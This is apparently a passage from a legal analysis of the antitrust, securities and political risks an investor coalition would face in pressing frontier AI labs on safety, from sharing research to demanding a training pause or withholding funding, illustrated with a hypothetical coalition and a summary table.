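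The closest precedent for a state investigation concerns Musk's social network, X. In 2023 the campaign group Media Matters reported that X was showing big companies' advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts, and advertisers left. Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, opened an investigation and demanded documents from Media Matters. The group sued, and in May 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington kept in place an order blocking the demand because it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. By then Media Matters had laid off staff, which it blamed on the cost of its legal battles.

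## What an investor coalition could ask of frontier labs

Investors worried about catastrophic risk can ask an AI lab for anything from a published test to a halt in training. The legal risk depends on the request and who joins it. The hypothetical case below keeps the investors the same and changes what they ask for.

### An invented coalition

Six investors own shares in two competing developers. Lab A is private and about to raise money. Lab B is listed on the Nasdaq, and all its shares carry equal votes.

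| Investor | Share of lab A | Share of lab B |
|---|---|---|
| US index manager | 5% | 7% |
| Venture investor | 8% | 3% |
| State pension fund | 2% | 2% |
| European fund | 2% | 1.5% |
| Church pension fund | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Insurer | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Total | 18% | 14% |

A cloud company joins them. It holds 27% of lab A and nothing in lab B, and it sells models that compete with both labs' models. Microsoft is in a similar position at OpenAI. According to AI Central, Microsoft also has rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032 and a share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030.

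The cloud company's financial incentives differ from those of the six investors. If the coalition persuades lab B to delay a product, lab B might lose $100 million in profit, of which $40 million would go to lab A and $30 million to the cloud company's own models. The six investors would lose $14 million through lab B and recover $7.2 million through lab A, a net loss of $6.8 million. The cloud company would gain $40.8 million, including $10.8 million through lab A. The six could show a jury that their request went against their immediate financial interest, which makes a cartel less plausible, but the cloud company could not. The index manager would need to check its other holdings before making this argument, because it probably owns shares in the cloud company too.

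Law360's *Navigating Antitrust Considerations in ESG Collaborations* lists the most important factors in judging joint projects: the purpose of the agreement, whether it limits members' independent decisions, how much market power they have, and what information they share. These factors explain most of the differences between the eight actions below, which are ordered roughly from safest to riskiest.

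Predictions about the riskier requests are uncertain. Columbia Law School stresses that the judge in the coal case, the closest precedent, has not yet considered the economic evidence. Politics could also change who sues. Koenig reports that Democrats will take over as attorneys general in Ohio and Georgia too, and that observers expect broader state action on competition issues that the Trump administration has neglected. These officials may care less about shareholder campaigns on climate, but they could well be interested in a cloud company that owns 27% of a lab and has competing models of its own.

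### Sharing research and lobbying

Coalition members could start by sharing published research on AI risk. Their agreement to do so would restrain nobody. A hostile lawyer could argue only that the meetings gave them an opportunity to conspire about something else, which proves little by itself. American and European authorities would almost certainly take no action against them.

The legal risk comes from what members add to the research. In 2019 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined two asset managers about £415,000 in total because each had exchanged information with a third manager about the prices they were willing to pay for new shares. The third firm avoided a fine by reporting the conduct. The six would also risk fines if they discussed what each would bid in lab A's funding round.

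Lobbying is almost as safe legally, and it lets the members ask for much more. They can jointly ask Congress to stop all large training runs, because any restraint would come from the law. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) says the cleanest solution would be a statute requiring developers to stop at set capability thresholds, though it is also the least likely to come soon. The cloud company and the labs could also sign the petition.

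If the members later pressed the labs in private, a plaintiff could still quote the petition, as the subscribers in *Buist* quote the employees' letter of July 2026. European law has no exact equivalent of the American lobbying doctrine, but authorities there normally accept genuine lobbying, so the answer is almost as certain.

### A joint letter and a shareholder proposal

Next, the coalition could write to both labs asking them to publish safety test results and report serious incidents. The members would agree on the wording but would not promise to vote a certain way, and each lab could publish its results without changing the models it sells. The FTC and Justice Department wrote in their *Statement of Interest* (2025) that using shares to improve oversight and reporting generally benefits consumers and would not violate the Clayton Act.

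A plaintiff would compare the letter with the one the Texas cinema manager sent to eight film distributors. The comparison is weak if each lab has its own reasons to publish. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety information with new models and to report critical incidents. Two labs that publish similar reports may therefore simply be obeying the same law.

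Test results can also reveal a lab's plans. If lab A publishes results for an unreleased model, lab B learns that a launch is near and what the model can do. According to Lawfare, OpenAI and Anthropic tested only publicly released models when they evaluated each other's systems in 2025, possibly because they feared regulatory scrutiny. The coalition should therefore ask for results on the day of release. With that limit, the letter is probably lawful in the US and Europe. The cloud company's signature would add little pressure and some risk, because the company competes with lab B and would be asking how lab B tests its products.

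The state pension fund, the European fund and the church fund could then file a shareholder proposal at lab B asking its board to publish the same results. This carries little more antitrust risk than the letter, because the proposal concerns one company, every shareholder can vote on it, and the board can ignore the outcome. The cloud company cannot file because it owns no shares in lab B.

The extra risk comes from securities law and politics. If all six promise to support the proposal, they become a group with 14% and must report it, and the index manager can no longer use the short form for its own 7%. Republican staff in the House described proposals as the way a climate cartel enforced its demands, so officials may treat this one the same way. European rules are more relaxed, and investors in a listed European company could normally even agree to vote together on such a resolution.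 The proposal is probably lawful in both places as long as nobody in the US promises a vote. However, the proposal route may no longer exist in 2028, because the SEC wants to abolish it.

### A safety covenant at one lab, then at two

A covenant is a promise in a financing contract. When lab A raises money, the investors could require it to hold back any model that an outside auditor finds can help design a pathogen, until the auditor confirms a fix. PRI (2024) counts talks with the managers of private companies as engagement, but a covenant goes further because it binds lab A. The covenant is clearly an agreement, and it restrains when lab A can sell some of its models.

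The six have a good defence. An accident could destroy the money they are about to invest, and they lose if the covenant makes lab A fall behind. If the covenant costs lab A $100 million and lab B gains $40 million of that, the six lose $18 million and recover only $5.6 million. They could also cite the agencies' tolerance of active investing at a single company. A plaintiff would answer that the six compete to supply capital and have agreed on a term that each should have negotiated alone. A court would probably apply the rule of reason and accept the covenant as part of a joint financing. European authorities would ask whether the financing needed the covenant, and would probably also accept it.

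The cloud company's participation would change the analysis, because it would give a competitor a say over when lab A may release its models. The FTC's 2007 settlement with the two private equity firms dealt with a similar problem by barring them from influencing one pipeline company while they held an interest in its rival. The cloud company could likewise invest in the round without any right to negotiate, enforce or waive the covenant.

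The risk rises if the six then ask lab B for the same covenant. They now lose less from a delay at either lab, because fewer customers can switch between the two. The labs have also signed matching promises. The Supreme Court faced a similar pattern in *United States v. Masonite* (1942). Masonite, which made building boards, signed separate contracts with its competitors. Each competitor at first wanted its contract whatever the others did, but each learned the arrangement's purpose and scope as it went on, and the Court held that this was enough for a conspiracy. Lab B, a listed company, might have to disclose its covenant to shareholders, so lab A could easily learn of it.

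*Masonite* was about fixing prices, though, and lenders put identical accounting covenants in many loans without anyone thinking the borrowers have conspired. A covenant that only requires an audit is close to this practice and probably lawful, even if both labs accept it. A covenant that blocks releases at both labs is much riskier, especially if it binds each lab only once the other signs. A European authority would also see it as a limit on competition, which the labs and investors would have to justify under the exemption test. No court has decided a case like this, so these predictions are little better than careful guesses.

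### A pause and a refusal to fund

The coalition could instead demand a six-month pause from every lab on training that uses more than a set amount of computing power. The investors would have agreed with each other on the demand, but whether the labs had also agreed with each other would depend on how they responded.

Public calls for a pause have had little effect so far. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute collected tens of thousands of signatures for a six-month pause. No lab paused, and Felstead points out that none could be confident the others would follow. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers did so in a way it could verify. For its demand to work, a coalition would therefore have to assure each lab that the others would comply, which would make the coalition the hub of a conspiracy. Felstead notes a related problem with agreements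 among labs, which is that the commitments, verification and penalties that make a pause effective also prove that the labs have an agreement.

The coalition's best argument is that a demand is merely an opinion if every lab remains free to refuse it. It could also cite the Michigan energy case, in which, according to Mondaq's *Michigan's Novel Antitrust Climate Suit Against Energy Companies Dismissed* (2026), the judge held that less innovation and variety did not count as antitrust injury unless customers also paid more or output fell. That reasoning would make it harder for subscribers to sue over a slower model. But it is one trial judge's view, and the federal government can sue without showing an injury of its own.

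The agencies would argue that a pause reduces output even if the number of models trained keeps rising. If the labs trained six large models last year and would have trained twelve this year, but train only nine because of the pause, the agencies would count a loss of three. The safe harbour would not help, because the statute also withholds it from investors who attempt to lessen competition, so the six investors could lose it even if every lab refused.

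If the labs pause together in response, a US court could well find their agreement illegal per se and hold the coalition liable for arranging it. If they refuse, the six still face a serious risk of a long lawsuit, but a plaintiff would struggle to prove harm. European law is at least as strict. Article 101 of the EU treaty specifically prohibits agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". A joint pause limits technical development, and the Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. An exemption is possible, but investors should not count on one.

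Finally, the members could agree not to give lab A any new money until it pauses. A plaintiff would call this a group boycott, because the agreement is explicit and has a named target. In the coal case, the Justice Department and the FTC urged courts to ensure that asset managers do not deprive companies of the capital they need to "invest and expand". According to Kelley Drye, several states have investigated financial firms' joint climate commitments as alleged boycotts of fossil fuels and plastics.

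The six can reply that lab A has other sources of money. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its listing alone, so a lab that loses $2 billion from six investors may be hardly affected. A court that followed the Dallas ruling against X would also want proof that customers were harmed, and harm is unlikely if lab A replaces the money within weeks. The six would therefore probably face the rule of reason, and might win. European authorities would be stricter, because they generally treat a collective boycott as harmful by its nature.

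The cloud company can withhold money and also computing power, which lab A may be unable to replace. Because a competitor would then be cutting off something its rival needs, the refusal would come close to the boycotts that courts condemn per se. A pause at every lab would affect more customers and could lead to larger damages. The refusal is still riskier, because the members could hardly deny their agreement and because it can do harm whether or not any lab goes along with it.

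| Action | Agreement, and what it restrains | US, with the cloud company | US, the six investors only | Europe, the six investors only | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share public research | To share papers; nothing | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Almost certain |
| Petition government | To lobby; any restraint comes from the law | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Almost certain |
| Joint letter on tests and incidents | On the wording; nothing, if results come at release | Probably lawful | Probably lawful | Probably lawful | Fairly sure |
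| Co-filed proposal at lab B | To file; nothing | It cannot file | Lawful if nobody promises a vote | Lawful | Fairly sure |
| Safety covenant at lab A | A contract; some of lab A's releases | Serious risk | Probably lawful | Probably lawful | Fairly sure |
| Same covenant at both labs | Matching contracts; releases at two rivals | Probably unlawful if it blocks releases | Audit only: probably lawful. Blocked releases: open | Same | Unsure |
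| Demand that all labs pause | On the demand; development at every lab | Probably unlawful, perhaps per se | High risk, and probably unlawful if the labs pause together | Probably unlawful without an exemption | Fairly sure if the labs comply, unsure if they refuse |
| Refuse to fund lab A | Not to invest; lab A's capital | Probably unlawful, perhaps per se | Depends on their share of lab A's possible funding | Probably unlawful | Fairly sure with the cloud company, unsure without |

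### How the answers change with the facts

If the cloud company leaves, the coalition's stake in lab A falls from 45% to 18%, and the coalition loses its influence over lab A's computing power. But the covenant at lab A becomes much easier to defend, and the refusal to fund looks less like an attack by a competitor. The cloud company still has to be careful when it acts alone, because its 27% stake is larger than the 23% stake that gave du Pont too much influence over General Motors.

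A joint answer from the labs creates the most antitrust risk when the coalition has asked them to restrict something. Labs that jointly promise to publish test results in the same format have agreed on a reporting standard, which is usually lawful. If they jointly promise to pause development, they are competitors agreeing to restrict their work, and the investors helped arrange it.

The labs could form an illegal agreement without signing anything. The agencies' brief cites *United States v. Foley* (1979), in which a businessman told competitors over dinner that he planned to raise his prices and did not care what they did. The others indicated that they would do something similar, and raised their prices too. An appeals court upheld their criminal convictions. A coalition that invites both labs to one meeting could create the same situation if lab A announces that it will pause and lab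 B indicates that it agrees.

Sharing release plans can raise prices even if nobody agrees to slow down. The cloud company might expect lab A to launch a new model in January, and plan to cut its own model's price from $10 to $8 per million words to keep its customers. At a coalition meeting, the venture investor mentions that lab A has postponed the launch until June, so the cloud company keeps its price at $10 for five more months. If its customers buy 100 million of these million-word units a month, they pay an extra $1 billion over that period.

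A US court would apply the rule of reason to such an exchange, unless it was part of a wider agreement to fix prices or output. The European Commission often treats an exchange of competitors' future plans as unlawful without proof of effect, and the EU's top court has held that a single meeting can be enough to break the law. A competitor that listens in silence may have to prove that it ignored what it heard. Lab B's plans also raise a securities law problem, because investors who trade on confidential news about a listed company may be guilty of insider trading.

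### What the safeguards cost

Bloomberg Government's *ESG Collaborations Face Challenges Without Safe Harbor Guidance* recommends a written agenda, minutes, an antitrust compliance statement and an antitrust lawyer at every meeting. These precautions cost money and make conversation less frank, but they take away almost no leverage. A lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour for a two-hour meeting each month costs $24,000 a year, which is negligible for the index manager but could be more than the church fund spends on AI. Minutes can also become evidence against a coalition. The House committee's best evidence against Climate Action 100+ came from minutes of a 2020 meeting.

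Members should not share commercially sensitive data. If they want to compare companies, they should give the data to an independent third party that publishes only anonymous results. Anonymity fails when only a few labs take part. If there are two and lab A scored 70, it can work out from an average of 80 that lab B scored 90. Anonymous results also stop investors from naming the lab that did worst, and naming is often their most effective form of pressure. Asking each lab to publish its own scores has fewer drawbacks for the coalition than collecting them.

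Bloomberg Government also advises against mandatory terms, so that each participant decides alone whether to adopt a standard or goal. The coalition then can't promise lab B's directors a 14% voting block. Vanguard's *Settlement Agreement* (2026), published by the Missouri Attorney General's Office, goes much further. It requires Vanguard to tell each company at the start of every meeting that it does not intend to influence strategy, that its support for directors does not depend on anything discussed, and that it cannot reveal how it will vote. A director who hears this knows that refusing a request will probably have no consequences.

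Of the antitrust precautions a coalition could take, meeting the labs separately would probably limit it the most. Cleary Gottlieb advises companies not to meet as a group with competitors and their shared shareholders, and not to base decisions on shareholders' promises to press the competitors too. A coalition that followed the same rule could not tell one lab what another had decided, which is what a lab afraid of falling behind most wants to know. It would have to choose requests that each lab has reason to accept whatever the others do, such as a test that business customers value.

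In hard cases, lawyers suggest asking the Justice Department or the FTC for advice on the plan. Doing so brings delay and publicity, which might be worth accepting for the covenant at two labs, where the law is least clear and a favourable answer would help most.

These precautions work best for requests that are already fairly safe. They would do little for the joint pause, which would still be an agreement to restrict development however carefully it was recorded. The agencies' brief makes a similar point by citing a 1945 case against the Associated Press, in which the Supreme Court held that competitors cannot protect an unlawful arrangement by turning it into a membership organisation.

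### Which members could take part

If the index manager were Vanguard, its settlement would let it vote for the proposal at lab B but not file it or ask other shareholders for their votes. These limits apply only to US companies registered with the SEC, so they do not cover a private company like lab A. They also exempt funds based abroad or run by outside managers. The ban on joining groups that advocate output targets also covers Vanguard's US subsidiaries, but they could probably still join a coalition that asked only for published tests.

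BlackRock and State Street have made no such promises, but a coalition should not expect much more from them. Ropes & Gray's *Vanguard Settles Texas Coal Antitrust Suit* (2026) argues that the terms largely reflect what asset managers already did. This is a fair description of the ban on filing proposals, since none of the three managers had filed any at the coal companies. It is less accurate for leaving the PRI, which thousands of investors have joined. Any index manager would probably vote on the proposal and decline any riskier request.

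The state pension fund's options depend on its state. A Californian fund could sign the letter and file the proposal if its trustees recorded a financial reason. A Florida fund would have to show that only financial factors had influenced its decision, and that would be easier for a safety audit at one lab than for a pause at all of them. Texas's boycott law does not cover AI, so it would not stop a Texas fund from signing. A new attorney general may enforce such laws less eagerly, but they remain law until a legislature repeals them or a court strikes them down.

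The European fund has the fewest formal constraints of the six, because no settlement binds it and American anti-ESG laws mostly regulate American public money. It could take part in everything up to the covenant at lab A. It would still face US antitrust law if the coalition restrained American labs, and losing American clients is a real risk. Nine of the ten financial companies on Texas's first boycott list in 2022 were European. According to Simpson Thacher (2026), the trade group that challenged the law sued on behalf of two members whose funds Texas had listed, so the law affects smaller firms too.

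The venture investor has the most influence over lab A and faces the fewest rules against using it. It routinely negotiates the terms of funding rounds, and anti-ESG laws barely affect it unless it raises money from public funds in states that have them. But it owns 8% of lab A and 3% of lab B and may know both labs' plans. It cannot put directors on both boards, and it should keep the people who deal with lab A apart from those who deal with lab B. It would do best to negotiate the covenant at lab A itself and stay out of the coalition's meetings.

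That would leave the state pension fund, the European fund and the church fund to send the letter and file the proposal. Together they own only 3.75% of lab B, so the outcome of the vote would depend on the index manager's 7% and on shareholders outside the coalition.
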